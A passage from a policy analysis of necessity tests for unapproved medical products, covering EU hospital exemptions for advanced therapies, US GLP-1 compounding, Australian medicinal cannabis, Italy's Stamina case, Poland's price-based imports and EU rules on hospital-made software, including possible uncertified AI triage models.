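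The Dutch regulator had approved 16 products by early 2025, but only three were still available. Short approval periods may explain part of that drop, though hospitals also abandon therapies for scientific and financial reasons. Italy authorises treatment for one patient at a time, which gives the regulator the most chances to reconsider the alternatives but requires far more paperwork.

### A second route to market?

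Companies that develop advanced therapies complain that the exemption has become a way to supply products without EU assessment. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies, research institutions and patient groups, said in Pink Sheet's *EU Pharma Revision Of Hospital Exemptions For ATMPs 'Is Unsatisfactory'* that the Commission's proposed reform would do little to prevent over-use. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *CTGTs face increased competition by hospital exemption in Europe*, EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, stresses that regulators need evidence that many hospital preparations lack.

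As with certified AI products, the worry is that a firm gains little from paying for assessment if a rival can skip it. Depending on the country, a hospital using the exemption may need much less evidence, and its product will usually be cheaper, so a company may decide that the European market isn't worth the expense. Citeline's *Expanding Hospital Exemptions For ATMPs Could Make Europe Less Attractive To Investors* reports a similar warning from speakers at an industry symposium. They had an obvious interest in saying so, though Citeline attributed the warning to regulators as well as industry.

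Several findings by Rodés Sánchez and colleagues support the charge. Of the 51 organisations they identified as holding approvals, 14 were private companies. In most of the countries with rules, the product need not be made in the hospital that treats the patient, so one manufacturer can supply several hospitals. Only three manufacturers were using the exemption as a step towards EU authorisation. Poland, which had approved more exempted products than any other state, requires no pre-clinical or clinical data and has no formal procedure for monitoring safety. A product could stay in use there for years without anyone collecting the evidence the EMA would want.

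Other findings count against it. Public and university hospitals held 26 of the 51 approvals, and non-profit institutions and research centres held another ten. The private companies are usually involved only in manufacturing. If most exempted products have no authorised rival, they can't be taking many patients from authorised products. A company could answer that the shortage of authorised rivals is itself the damage, because firms stay out of fields where hospitals can undercut them. The figures fit either account. Patient numbers would help decide between them, but those the researchers collected mix exempted treatment with clinical trials, compassionate use and treatment from before the 2007 regulation.

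The hospitals reply that many of these therapies would otherwise not exist. The diseases are often too rare to interest a company, and sometimes too rare for a proper trial. EU authorisation usually costs more than a hospital can afford and requires regulatory expertise that few have. Hospitals also generally base their prices on cost. Even an authorised therapy may need a non-profit to keep it available. In Italy, the non-profit Fondazione Telethon took over the marketing authorisation for Strimvelis, a gene therapy for a rare disease, from its original holder.

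The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Most of the company representatives who answered the survey valued the exemption for patients with no alternative. They object mainly to exempted products that compete with authorised ones, and a necessity test is meant to exclude those products. Among all respondents, 53% considered aiming for eventual EU authorisation a useful or essential practice, and 15% considered it a bad one. These percentages are only a rough guide to opinion in the field, because the researchers sent the survey to people already involved in the study or its conference, and academics outnumbered drug companies by about two to one.

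### ARI-0001 and two other test cases

ARI-0001, developed at the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, is a CAR-T therapy for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer. In CAR-T therapy, technicians take immune cells from the patient, alter their genes so that they attack the cancer, and return them to the patient's blood. Several public grants and a crowdfunding campaign paid for ARI-0001's development, and the Spanish regulator approved it under the exemption. Drug companies also sell CAR-T therapies, so the two sides would be expected to clash over a product like this.

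ARI-0001 is a poor example of an easy way round vetting, because Spain has some of the strictest data requirements in the EU and explicitly asks for clinical trial data. Its regulator can take up to 210 days to review an application, compared with 14 in Denmark, and the first approval lasts three years. In December 2021, ARI-0001 also entered PRIME, the EMA's scheme that gives extra support to promising medicines. In this case, the exemption seems to have helped a public hospital move towards full assessment, as its defenders say it should.

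But progress toward authorisation has been slow. More than three years after ARI-0001 entered PRIME, Rodés Sánchez and colleagues still listed its status as PRIME membership, but gave an actual or expected start date for the EMA's evaluation of the two other products seeking authorisation. Meanwhile, the hospital can treat Spanish patients with public support and without paying for an EU-wide application. Companies object to this.

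Whether ARI-0001 passes a necessity test depends on the patient. If an authorised CAR-T therapy covered this leukaemia only up to a certain age, patients above that age would have no authorised equivalent. The Dutch rule would automatically distinguish them from younger patients. Spain decides case by case, which lets it consider a relapse or a long wait for the commercial product but makes the result harder for a rival company to predict or challenge. Judging the industry's complaint fairly would require knowing how many of the patients who received ARI-0001 could have had an authorised therapy in time, and at what price.

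Of the other two products seeking authorisation, one is a gel containing cartilage cells that TETEC, a German company, supplies under the exemption. The EMA began evaluating it in December 2023. It is the closest of the three to a second route to market, because a private firm has been supplying patients before the EMA has finished its assessment. But Germany accepts the exemption as a bridge to authorisation, and TETEC is using it that way. The other product is a therapy for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which is in the country with the longest list of restrictions. Strict national rules evidently do not prevent a hospital from developing a therapy to the point of seeking authorisation, but three products out of 110 are too few to show whether such rules encourage it.

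### The reform leaves the test to the member states

The European Commission proposed a revision of EU pharmaceutical law in April 2023. Advanced therapies soon became one of the main points of dispute, Iraola Iribarren (2024) reported for Euronews. Both sides wanted the national rules on the exemption to be more alike, but for different reasons. Industry wanted clearer limits and better evidence. In the *Joint Statement on Hospital Exemption in EU Pharmaceutical Directive* (2025), civil society groups and researchers complained that differing rules hinder export, so patients elsewhere miss out on therapies developed by public and non-profit bodies.

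The European Parliament gave the reform its final approval on 25 November 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement by a research network for children's medicines. The Official Journal published the new Directive, 2026/2649, on 3 December. It enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions do not apply until December 2028.

The final compromise text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February, keeps the exemption but still contains no necessity test for it. Article 2 of that text retains the main conditions, including non-routine preparation and use in a hospital in the same member state. Most of the additions concern evidence. Approval holders must report data on use, safety and efficacy to the national regulator at least once a year, in a standard format. The regulator must review the data and pass them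 to the EMA, which will keep a central repository. If a regulator withdraws an approval over doubts about safety or efficacy, the EMA must tell the other member states. Regulators must also advise developers who ask for help, including on how to obtain EU authorisation.

The omission of a necessity test can hardly be an oversight, because Article 3 of the same text contains a detailed one. It lets a member state temporarily allow the preparation of unauthorised medicines, for instance during a shortage, but only if the EU has no suitable authorised alternative or patients in that state cannot get it. Purely financial considerations do not count as a need. When the shortage ends, the regulator must revoke its approval. In other cases, it must review the need periodically and revoke the approval "without undue delay" once a suitable authorised medicine becomes available.

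Article 3 therefore covers most of what the national rules on the exemption leave vague. It sets a standard for the comparator, defines availability and specifies when permission ends. It also treats price very differently from the national definitions of unmet need, which a failed price negotiation can be enough to meet. If the legislators had applied the same test to advanced therapies, hospitals in many countries might have had to stop making products whose authorised alternatives were simply too expensive.

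Some states bar products that have an authorised alternative. Article 2 neither requires nor expressly forbids this, so the differences between states will probably persist. Much will depend on the further rules the Commission must adopt on the evidence applicants submit and on what "non-routine" preparation involves. A narrow definition of "non-routine" could rule out large-scale competition with authorised therapies without mentioning alternatives, while a broad one would let each state continue to decide for itself.

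The new reports could at least show how often exempted and authorised therapies overlap, if they include the right information. Data on use, safety and efficacy would not by themselves show whether a patient had another option. Rodés Sánchez and colleagues drafted a template for national reports with fields for why the exemption was justified and for each patient's previous treatments. If the Commission adopts those fields and adds one for the authorised therapies considered, outsiders could check for the first time how exempted therapies were compared with authorised ones. The EMA's first report on the exemption is due around the end of 2031.

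## How have users got round necessity tests?

Under many necessity tests, the person who states that no approved product will do also wants to use the unapproved one, and may earn money from it. Doctors, companies and governments have exploited this in four main ways. They have altered a product slightly so that the approved version no longer counted as the same product. They have used an exception meant for unusual patients so often that it became the normal route. They have let the urgency of a terrible disease override the other checks. They have also treated a high price as a medical need. Some of this was open policy, and some of the patients had needs that approved products didn't meet, so not all of it was dishonest.

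### A vitamin added to a weight-loss drug

Compounding is when a pharmacist makes a medicine for a particular patient, for example without a dye that the patient is allergic to. FDA does not review compounded drugs before pharmacies sell them, according to *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products*, a briefing by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Section 503A of the American drug statute therefore forbids pharmacies to make "essentially a copy" of a drug on the market regularly or in inordinate amounts.

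The restrictions on pharmacies copying drugs have two main exceptions, which together work as a necessity test. A pharmacy may copy a drug that is on FDA's shortage list, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Government's Warning Shot?*. Otherwise, the prescriber must determine that a change to the drug makes a "significant difference" for the individual patient.

For a few years, demand for the weight-loss and diabetes drugs semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) exceeded supply, and many pharmacies began making copies. The tirzepatide shortage ended in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage in February 2025, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國食藥局警告藥局非法仿製 GLP-1 減重糖尿病藥恐損健康* (康, 2026). Sellers who wanted to continue then needed the other exception, so some mixed the drug with a vitamin and offered it as a treatment tailored to the patient.

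Telehealth companies, which connect patients with prescribers online, sold compounded versions of GLP-1 drugs to a mass market. On 5 February 2026 Hims & Hers, one of the best known, announced a compounded semaglutide pill as an alternative to Wegovy. Mondaq's *FDA Tightens the Belt on GLP-1 Compounding, Escalating Threat of Enforcement* reports the announcement and suggests that the company seemed to be positioning its semaglutide as a "personalized medication". On 6 February FDA announced that it would restrict the supply of ingredients for such drugs, according to McDermott's *FDA's Makary declares upcoming crackdown on GLP-1 claims, importation*.

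FDA was slower to challenge the claim of a significant difference. Its warning letters of September 2025 were about misleading claims, and the 30 it sent to telehealth companies on 3 March 2026 were mostly about the same thing, according to Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance*. Venable's *FDA's Latest GLP 1 Crackdown* (2026) noted that FDA had still not addressed whether the drugs were copies. Another 25 letters about marketing followed in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). Marketing was probably easier to police because anyone can read an advertisement, whereas a "significant difference" is a medical judgment about one patient.

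In the marketing letters, FDA objected to websites that presented the compounded drugs as effectively the same as the approved ones. Once the shortages were over, that claim contradicted the sellers' legal position, which depended on the drugs being significantly different.

On 1 April 2026, FDA published an example that National Law Review took to suggest that semaglutide with an additive may still be a copy unless there is a strong justification for the individual patient. On 18 September, FDA sent a warning letter to Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder it had inspected in Houston the previous November. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reported that FDA accused the firm of copying the drugs in "inordinate amounts".

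The letter describes how the test had failed. According to 康 (2026), in *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視*, another Taiwanese report, some prescriptions contained no individual judgment about why the difference mattered, and many others repeated the same statement. FDA wrote that adding niacinamide or vitamin B12 did not by itself establish a significant difference, and it took the large volume of production as a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext. It also objected to telehealth platforms that gave prescribers a preset menu. Contracts required the doctors to use their own judgment, but FDA did not think this fixed a process that steered them to a predetermined choice. The letter is not a court ruling, and it came 19 months after the semaglutide shortage had ended.

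The comparator was the part of the test that failed. Adding a vitamin to the compounded version was enough to exclude the approved drug, the obvious comparator. The prescriber certified the difference, often through a platform whose income depended on selling the compounded version, so a doctor who decided that the approved drug would do was in effect turning away a customer.

Defenders of compounding say that it widens access, lowers prices and helps patients who need an individual version, according to *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026), a report from a health industry conference. Some patients do need one, and FDA makes a small allowance for pharmacies that serve them. It does not currently intend to act against a pharmacy that fills no more than four prescriptions a month for a given copy.

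Patients had a strong argument from price while semaglutide injections cost $1,349 a month. By March 2026 they could buy the injections for $199 to $349 through TrumpRx, a US government website for discounted drugs (Pharmacy Times, 2026). *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that nearly one in five patients was still taking a cheaper compounded version that July. Many of them presumably had a genuine complaint about price. But the American rule treats a drug as unavailable only if it is in shortage, so their prescriptions had to describe a clinical difference instead.

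### Australia's mass market in unapproved cannabis

As written, Australia's rule for unapproved medicines requires practitioners to consider a broad range of alternatives. A practitioner must see a clinical need, and may turn to an unapproved cannabis product only "after all other suitable ARTG products have been considered or trialled", according to the country's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA, 2026). The ARTG is the national register of approved medicines and devices, so the alternatives include any suitable registered treatment, whether or not it contains cannabis.

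Australia's register includes only two cannabis medicines, one for muscle spasticity in multiple sclerosis and one for rare, severe forms of epilepsy. More than 1,000 unapproved products are also available, and doctors prescribe them mostly for chronic pain, anxiety and sleep disorders, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Medicinal cannabis goes mainstream, but safety concerns are growing*. All three conditions have many registered treatments. If doctors had applied the rule strictly, they might have prescribed unapproved cannabis only to people whom those treatments had not helped. Instead, unapproved products make up 99% of the medicinal cannabis that doctors prescribe in Australia.

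The products reach patients by two routes. Under the Special Access Scheme, a practitioner either applies to the TGA or notifies it about an individual patient, depending on the category. An "authorised prescriber" has standing permission to treat a class of patients without applying for each one. Australian Pharmacist's *Navigating the Special Access Scheme* reports that the TGA received more than 264,000 submissions under the scheme in 2023 for all unapproved medicines, compared with fewer than 60,000 a decade earlier. For cannabis, The Medical Republic's *High-THC cannabis products outpace evidence* counts more than 383,000 approvals from Queensland and more than 354,000 from Victoria over the past decade in the category that requires an application. Those counts do not include supply through authorised prescribers.

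By comparison, the FDA received 2,398 compassionate-use requests for drugs and biologics in fiscal 2023, although the US has more than ten times Australia's population. The schemes differ too much for an exact comparison, but only the American programme is plainly still an exception. Australia's 264,000 submissions a year amount to over 700 a day, including weekends, which is too many for anyone at the TGA to look closely at whether each patient had already tried the registered drugs.

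Adequacy was the weak part of this test. A doctor has to consider the registered alternatives, which can take a few seconds, but the wording doesn't require trialling them. Any single prescription might be reasonable, so a reviewer would notice a problem only by looking at thousands together and asking why registered medicines were failing so many people.

In Australia, the practitioner who prescribed medicinal cannabis also certified that the patient needed it, and some practitioners worked for companies with a direct interest in that decision. MMJDaily's *Australian medicinal cannabis sales fall nearly 30% in second half of 2025* (2026), a trade press article, describes firms that owned cannabis brands and also ran the clinics that prescribed them. Some clinics held extremely brief consultations and failed to check prescription monitoring systems. The regulator of the health professions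 warned practitioners to put patients' wellbeing ahead of profit. If enforcement caused much of the fall in sales, a good deal of the earlier prescribing had little to do with need, but a crowded market could also have contributed to the fall.

Calling all of this evasion would be unfair. Some people with chronic pain have tried the registered drugs without relief, or have good reason to fear years on opioids. The government also tolerated the growth, and has used one category of the Special Access Scheme to carry out policy on products that fit badly into the ordinary system, including cannabis and nicotine vapes. A company that makes a plant extract it can't easily patent may never recover the cost of registering it, but being able to sell through the exception gives it even less reason to register.

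The TGA opened a review in August 2025. According to its consultation paper, TGA (2025), the access schemes were originally meant for experimental products. The regulator asked whether its oversight was appropriate and whether the products carried safety risks, especially those containing THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis (TGA, *Reviewing the safety and regulatory oversight of unapproved medicinal cannabis products*). In its response to the feedback, the TGA acknowledged that some respondents thought the access model might need updating (Mallesons, *The TGA's medicinal cannabis products review*, 2026). By early April 2026 it had announced no reforms.

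### Stamina and the pressure to treat dying children

Italy's Stamina affair is the hardest of these cases to judge, because the patients' need was real. The Stamina Foundation, based in Brescia, offered people with incurable diseases a mixture of stem cells prepared from their own bodies. Its president, Davide Vannoni, was a psychologist. Nature's *Stem-cell ruling riles researchers* (2013) reported that no published evidence showed the treatment worked, and that the authorities had banned it repeatedly over six years.

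A public hospital in Brescia nevertheless made an agreement with the foundation. Stamina prepared the cells in a hospital laboratory, and patients received them there at public expense. Science-Based Medicine's *Undermining the regulation of stem cell therapies in Italy* notes that the laboratory's standards were suitable for handling bone marrow and cord blood but not for growing cells in culture. Families also went to court, and some judges authorised the treatment as an emergency measure.

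After weeks of media pressure, Italy's outgoing health minister, Renato Balduzzi, announced on 21 March 2013 that 32 terminally ill patients, mostly children, could receive Stamina's stem cells under compassionate use. Zielinska, in *Stem-Cell Cocktail Given Green Light*, reported that he acted against the advice of Italy's medicines regulator. Two days later hundreds of people demonstrated in Rome, and patient groups wanted the treatment for anyone with an incurable illness. On 22 May parliament passed a law that let dozens of existing patients continue and provided for 18 months of clinical trials. But according to Medical Xpress' *Italy approves law on controversial stem cell therapy* (2013), lawmakers also required the cells to be properly manufactured, a standard Stamina had not met.

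The government set aside €3 million for the trial but cancelled it later that year because the health ministry found the documentation inadequate and the method unsafe, as BioEdge's *Italy cancels controversial stem cell trial* reported. Vannoni called the reasons "totally unfounded". Nature's *Leaked files slam stem-cell therapy* described documents that raised serious doubts about the treatment's safety and efficacy and showed that Stamina had overstated its successes. When the trial was cancelled, dozens of patients were still receiving the treatment and a hundred more were on a waiting list in Brescia.

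No approved drug could cure these children, so on a simple reading Stamina passed the necessity test. But its supporters described the need too broadly, as "something for an incurable disease". Every unproven treatment meets that description, and no approved one can compete with it. The children needed a treatment with some prospect of helping them, and nobody had shown that Stamina offered one. A separate benefit-risk test should have caught this, but the emergency made it politically difficult to insist on one.

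Judges and a minister effectively certified that the treatment was necessary, though they knew less about it than the regulator they overruled. There is no sign that they stood to gain money, but a minister under attack in the press could expect some relief from agreeing. The foundation gained the use of a public hospital, national publicity and the promise of a state-funded trial.

The Italian families argued that their children were dying and had little to lose. The American Right to Try law rests on a similar appeal to personal choice. But a dying child can still lose time, comfort or safety to a bad treatment, and the families wanted the state to provide the treatment. In a statement carried in EuroStemCell's *Scientists raise alarm as Italian Government rules on unproven stem cell therapy*, critics accepted that individuals may choose a worthless remedy but denied that public hospitals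 should have to prepare it. That answer is reasonable on public provision, but it doesn't help a parent who has run out of options.

### Poland puts price into the test

Poland allowed doctors and hospitals to import a medicine without Polish or EU authorisation if a patient's life or health depended on it. The imported medicine could not normally have the same active substance, dose and form as one already authorised in Poland. But the law, as amended in 2007, made an exception if the imported version had a "competitive" price. The European Commission objected in June 2008 and took Poland to court in April 2010.

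The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (troisième chambre)* (2012) describes a more careful procedure than those in the other three cases. The treating doctor had to state the need, a specialist consultant had to confirm it, and the health minister had to approve the import. The application normally named the patient and gave the quantity and the length of treatment. The doctor also signed to acknowledge that the medicine was unauthorised and to accept responsibility for its use. Poland said it used the price exception only rarely.

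Poland argued that EU law lets states make exceptions for patients' "special needs", and that a cheaper import might be the only way to treat someone with little money. It added that states could legitimately consider the finances of the national health insurance scheme when deciding on imports. The Commission replied that Poland's rule was not limited to individual patients with unusual conditions and could allow imports on a larger scale.

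On 29 March 2012 the Court ruled against Poland. It held that a special need must be individual and medical, and that the exception covers only cases where no authorised equivalent exists or the equivalent is unavailable on the national market. Financial considerations "cannot, in themselves" create such a need, according to the Court's press release, *Polish legislation authorising the placing on the market of foreign medicinal products* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012). States can still deal with cost by setting prices and deciding what their insurance schemes reimburse.

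Poland stretched the meaning of availability, so that an authorised medicine on the pharmacy shelf could count as missing because an equivalent import cost less. Equivalence was not in dispute, since the exception applied only to medicines with the same substance, dose and form. Requiring three people to approve each import was a weak safeguard, because the law allowed all three to treat price as a legitimate reason and the final decision belonged to a minister whose government wanted to protect the insurance scheme's budget.

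The ruling is persuasive as a rule for governments, because any cheap product could avoid authorisation if a lower price were enough. It is harder on patients, who cannot negotiate the price or change what their insurer covers. Many national rules on the hospital exemption are more favourable to patients when price talks fail. The difference matters less if the health system uses its other powers to make the authorised medicine affordable.

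### What the same tactics might look like with AI

All four tactics would probably be easier with software, though this is an inference from the medical cases. Suppose the emergency department wants to use its uncertified triage model on adults. Someone could write a custom prompt containing the hospital's abbreviations and staffing rules, then argue that no certified system offers the same thing, but that would be true of almost any prompt. A compounding pharmacy has to add a vitamin to make its product different, while a vendor could generate a different prompt for every customer in minutes, along with a matching statement of "unique need". Some customisation does matter, for instance if it lets a model handle notes in a language that the certified product can't process. But a description of the prompt won't show whether the difference changes how well the system ranks patients, which is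 what matters here.

High volume would also be harder to notice. Five hundred hospitals could each certify a need for the same model, and each application might look modest. But one approval could cover every patient a hospital treats, so counting approvals would understate use far more than it does for cannabis. The closest equivalent to the Australian clinics would be a vendor that offers to do the hospital's search for alternatives for free.

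An emergency could lead to the use of a model that would otherwise fail the test. During a bad winter, after newspapers report a death in a waiting room, a hospital director may find it very hard to refuse a tool meant to shorten queues. The overcrowding would be real, as the Italian children's illnesses were, but it would not show that the model ranks patients safely. Staff might then come to depend on the model, and switching it off in the spring could look like a cut in care.

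Saving money would probably be the most common motive for getting round a necessity test, and the least visible. Poland wrote price into its statute, so the Commission could see it and object. A hospital that wanted to avoid a licence fee could hide that motive by writing technical requirements that only the cheaper, uncertified model meets.

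## What happened when hospitals had to justify home-made software and tests?

EU law already applies a necessity test to some AI. A hospital may make its own medical devices, including software, and use them on patients without CE marking. Since 26 May 2021, Article 5(5)(c) of the Medical Devices Regulation has required the hospital to justify that no equivalent device on the market can meet those patients' needs. A separate regulation sets the same test for in vitro diagnostics, which examine samples such as blood or tissue, but EU lawmakers postponed that requirement, so hospital laboratories have not yet had to meet it.

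### When a hospital counts as a manufacturer

A hospital can come under the rule without writing a program from scratch. In its 2023 guidance on Article 5(5), the Medical Device Coordination Group treats a hospital as a manufacturer if it makes a device out of another type of product, combines products into a new device, or changes the purpose of a CE-marked device. A department that set up a general-purpose language model to rank its patients would therefore probably have made an in-house device, as would a hospital that used adult triage software on children.

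American compassionate-use rules don't cover unapproved uses of approved drugs, and the European rule has a similar but smaller gap. It applies to decisions by the institution, while national law governs a professional who uses a certified device outside its stated purpose. If one nurse tried the adult software on a child, the hospital would not have to justify anything under Article 5(5). A hospital could therefore avoid the test by having no policy and leaving the decision to its staff.

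In-house software must stay within one legal entity, but an entity can include several hospitals, and staff can use the software remotely. A large hospital group could therefore run one model at all its sites. The exemption also excludes manufacture on an "industrial scale", a term that neither regulation defines. The Coordination Group advises hospitals not to make more devices than they need, but this barely limits software, because a single copy can serve every patient. It also accepts that running a laboratory test on many specimens does not in itself make the test industrial. By the same reasoning, a triage model would keep its exemption however many patients it ranked, so keeping such software an exception depends mostly on the necessity test.

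A hospital using the exemption must still meet the relevant EU requirements for safety and performance, manage risks under a quality system, and correct problems that emerge in clinical use. But the hospital checks all this itself, whereas an independent organisation called a notified body must assess most commercial medical software before it gets CE marking.

### The market search and the written justification

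The hospital first defines the patients and what they need. The patients must share a disease, condition or other characteristic, and they may need a particular device or a particular level of performance. In one of the Coordination Group's examples, certified commercial tests can measure the hormone oestradiol in healthy women but are not sensitive enough for women with breast cancer who take aromatase inhibitors.

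In another, more permissive example, a hospital may combine two or more certified tests into one of its own if this spares patients extra, sometimes painful, sampling. The certified tests would presumably have given the right answers, so the need is to reduce the burden on patients. An emergency department could not easily use this argument to justify saving its nurses some typing, because the benefit has to reach the patients.

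Before making the device for the first time, the hospital should search the market. The Coordination Group suggests Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, along with manufacturers, distributors and scientific conferences. The hospital should describe its search procedure in its quality system. This is modest, but more than FDA asks of a doctor requesting an experimental drug.

The hospital then compares its device with whatever it has found. The comparison has three aspects:

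- Technical: similar design, conditions of use, specifications, principles of operation and critical performance.
- Biological: the same materials in contact with the same tissues or fluids. This will rarely matter for software.
- Clinical: the same condition or purpose, a similar population and the same kind of user.

The Coordination Group took this list from an annex written for a different purpose. A manufacturer seeking CE marking can sometimes rely on clinical data from another device, but only if the two are equivalent. A strict standard of equivalence protects patients in that case, because it stops the company from relying on evidence about a product that differs in some important way. In a necessity test, the same strictness favours the less-vetted product, because fewer vetted products count as equivalent alternatives to it.

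The certified triage product for adults might apply fixed scoring rules, while the hospital's language model reads the nurse's free text. The hospital could then record that the two are not equivalent solely because their principles of operation differ, even though both rank the same adults for the same purpose. Read literally, Article 5(5)(c) would be satisfied, because there would be no equivalent device to meet the patients' needs. An inspector could object that a difference in design is not a patient need. The guidance gives this objection some support, since under it the hospital should justify why the patients' needs cannot be met, and a list of technical differences does not do that. But the guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question.

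The literal reading would seriously weaken the test for AI. A hospital would nearly always pass, because almost any new model works differently from an older certified product.

The Coordination Group is stricter about price. A certified device counts as available if it is on the market in the hospital's own country and the hospital can obtain it under EU, national and local rules, even if the licence is expensive. The Group also excludes devices that hospitals make "purely for economic motives/financial interests" and without clinically relevant reasons, which is close to the Court's position in the Polish medicines case. But because of the word "purely", a hospital that mainly wants to avoid a licence fee may need only one respectable clinical reason to escape this exclusion.

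Finally, the hospital keeps a written justification, which the regulator can ask to see. Some countries may require the hospital to report the device, but EU law does not require anyone to approve the justification before the hospital uses the software. The Coordination Group's template for the hospital's public declaration has columns for each device's purpose, risk class and compliance with the safety requirements, but none for alternatives. A company selling certified triage software could therefore find out that a hospital had built its own, but not why the hospital had rejected the company's product. France, by contrast, publishes such reasons when it allows early access to a medicine.

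### When a certified rival appears later

A certified device may become available after a hospital has started using its own software. The Coordination Group expects hospitals to keep collecting information about certified devices and to review their justification "on a regular basis", but does not say how often. A new certified device does not invalidate the original justification, but if it proves at least equivalent to the hospital's software and meets the patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance, the hospital should begin switching to it.

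The guidance sets no deadline for this move and leaves the comparison to the hospital. A team that has spent three years building a model knows the most about both products but is poorly placed to judge whether the commercial one is just as good. Some delay is reasonable, because staff need training, the new product has to work with the hospital's records, and a rushed change in the middle of winter could harm patients. But without a deadline, an inspector would find it hard to tell a careful transition from one that nobody intended to finish.

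### Eight hospitals in Belgium

*Action thématique logiciels in-house* (2023), from Belgium's medicines and devices regulator, AFMPS, reports on visits to eight randomly chosen hospitals across the country, of which two were university hospitals, four were large or medium-sized and two were smaller. Inspectors asked the people in charge of IT whether the hospital wrote its own software, whether any of it was a medical device, and whether the hospital had taken account of Article 5(5).

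Three of the eight wrote software, mostly for administration, billing, archiving or internal communication. Software for these purposes does not count as a medical device. Only one hospital had software that did, a module in the electronic patient record that combined its data with current vital signs to assign each intensive-care patient to a risk class. This is close to triage and is the sort of task for which a hospital might now use a language model.

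The inspectors found that hospitals generally knew little or nothing about the legal conditions and so did not take enough account of them. The hospitals also had little expertise in working out whether software was a medical device. That is a more basic problem than a badly argued justification, because a hospital that doesn't realise its software is a medical device won't search the market for an alternative. AFMPS does not report whether the hospital with the intensive-care module had written a justification, or whether a certified product could have done the same work.

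Eight hospitals are too few to estimate how common such software is. If one of the eight has it, the true share among Belgian hospitals could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about half. The visits could also have missed some devices, because the inspectors spoke to IT managers, who may not know about a spreadsheet or script that a doctor wrote for one ward. The finding about awareness is more reliable. If most Belgian hospitals had known the rules well, the inspectors would have been unlikely to find such poor awareness overall in eight randomly chosen ones. Still, the guidance was only ten months old, and few of these hospitals had any reason to study it.

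The visits found only one device to which the test could apply, so they cannot show whether it stops bad software or blocks good software. They do show that a legal duty can exist for more than two years while the people who are supposed to carry it out remain unaware of it. A doctor seeking an experimental drug learns about the test while applying, but a hospital can write software and start using it without contacting anyone.

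On paper, a hospital that does not meet the conditions becomes an ordinary manufacturer and must comply with the full regulation, which for most medical software means bringing in a notified body. AFMPS described home-made software as fairly limited in Belgium at the time, but several hospitals were interested in making more. The agency said that future inspection programmes should cover it.

### Ten more years for devices, no test for diagnostics

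The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would change both regulations. A hospital making a medical device would still have to justify that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs. But if it later learned that a marketed device could meet them, it could keep making and using its own for up to ten years. For in vitro diagnostics, the proposal would remove the necessity test.

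Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that the requirement that no equivalent device exists would disappear, but doesn't mention that this change is limited to diagnostics. The distinction matters for most hospital software. A model that ranks patients from nurses' notes and vital signs is a medical device, so the hospital would still have to meet this requirement. A model that grades tumours from tissue samples would normally be a diagnostic, so a hospital could build one even if an excellent certified product were already on sale.

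| | Must the hospital show that no marketed device will do? | What happens if one appears later? | Can another institution use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU devices, current rule | Yes | Hospital should start moving to it, with no deadline | No |
| EU devices, proposed | Yes | Hospital may continue for up to ten years | Yes, if justified on health grounds |
| EU diagnostics, current rule | Yes, but not yet in force | As for devices | No |
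| EU diagnostics, proposed | No | Nothing | Yes, if justified on health grounds |
| Great Britain | No | Nothing | No |

The ten years would run from the date on which the hospital "becomes aware" that a marketed device can meet the need. This rewards hospitals for not searching the market, since yearly searches would soon start the ten-year period. A hospital that never searches can truthfully say it did not know, and a regulator would have to prove otherwise. The date on which a product entered Eudamed would be much easier to establish.

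The new wording also omits the word "equivalent", which the existing test includes. The ten-year clock starts when "a device" on the market can meet the patients' needs. A certified product that worked on different principles might therefore not count as equivalent, and so not prevent a hospital from starting to use a home-made one, yet still start the clock that same day. The new wording is better for AI on this point, since patients care whether the software ranks them correctly, not how it does so.

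With a ten-year transition period, the test would determine whether a hospital may start using uncertified software but would have little influence on when it stops. A hospital that learned of a certified rival in 2028 could keep its own system until 2038, by which time both products would probably have changed greatly. The proposed paragraph does not mention updates, so a hospital could replace the underlying model several times and claim that it was still using "its device". Under the present guidance, however, a modification that creates a new device counts as manufacturing and should require a fresh justification.

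The Commission would relax other conditions too. A hospital could pass its device to another health institution if public health, patient safety or a patient's health justified it, as long as both institutions tracked the device and the recipient reported any incidents. The Commission would also cut some paperwork, especially for laboratories accredited to ISO 15189, the quality standard for medical laboratories. Such a laboratory could publicly declare its accreditation instead of declaring that its tests meet the EU safety requirements. This is in tension with the Coordination Group's earlier advice that compliance with ISO 15189 is not enough for a laboratory that makes tests, because the standard does not cover manufacturing.

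### Are the Commission's reasons good enough?

The Commission wants the long transition period for devices to give hospitals legal certainty. It would drop the test for diagnostics because hospital-made diagnostics are important for preparing for and responding to public health emergencies.

The first reason has some merit. A hospital may hesitate to invest in software for a neglected group of patients if a company could make that software unlawful a year later by launching a rival. The company might also withdraw its product later. According to the Commission, the cost of meeting the present regulations has led manufacturers to withdraw some devices for small groups of patients. A hospital that had replaced its own system with such a product could be left with neither. This supports having a transition period, but the Commission does not explain why it should last ten years. Three years,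 with an extension if the certified product seemed likely to be withdrawn, would have addressed much the same concern.

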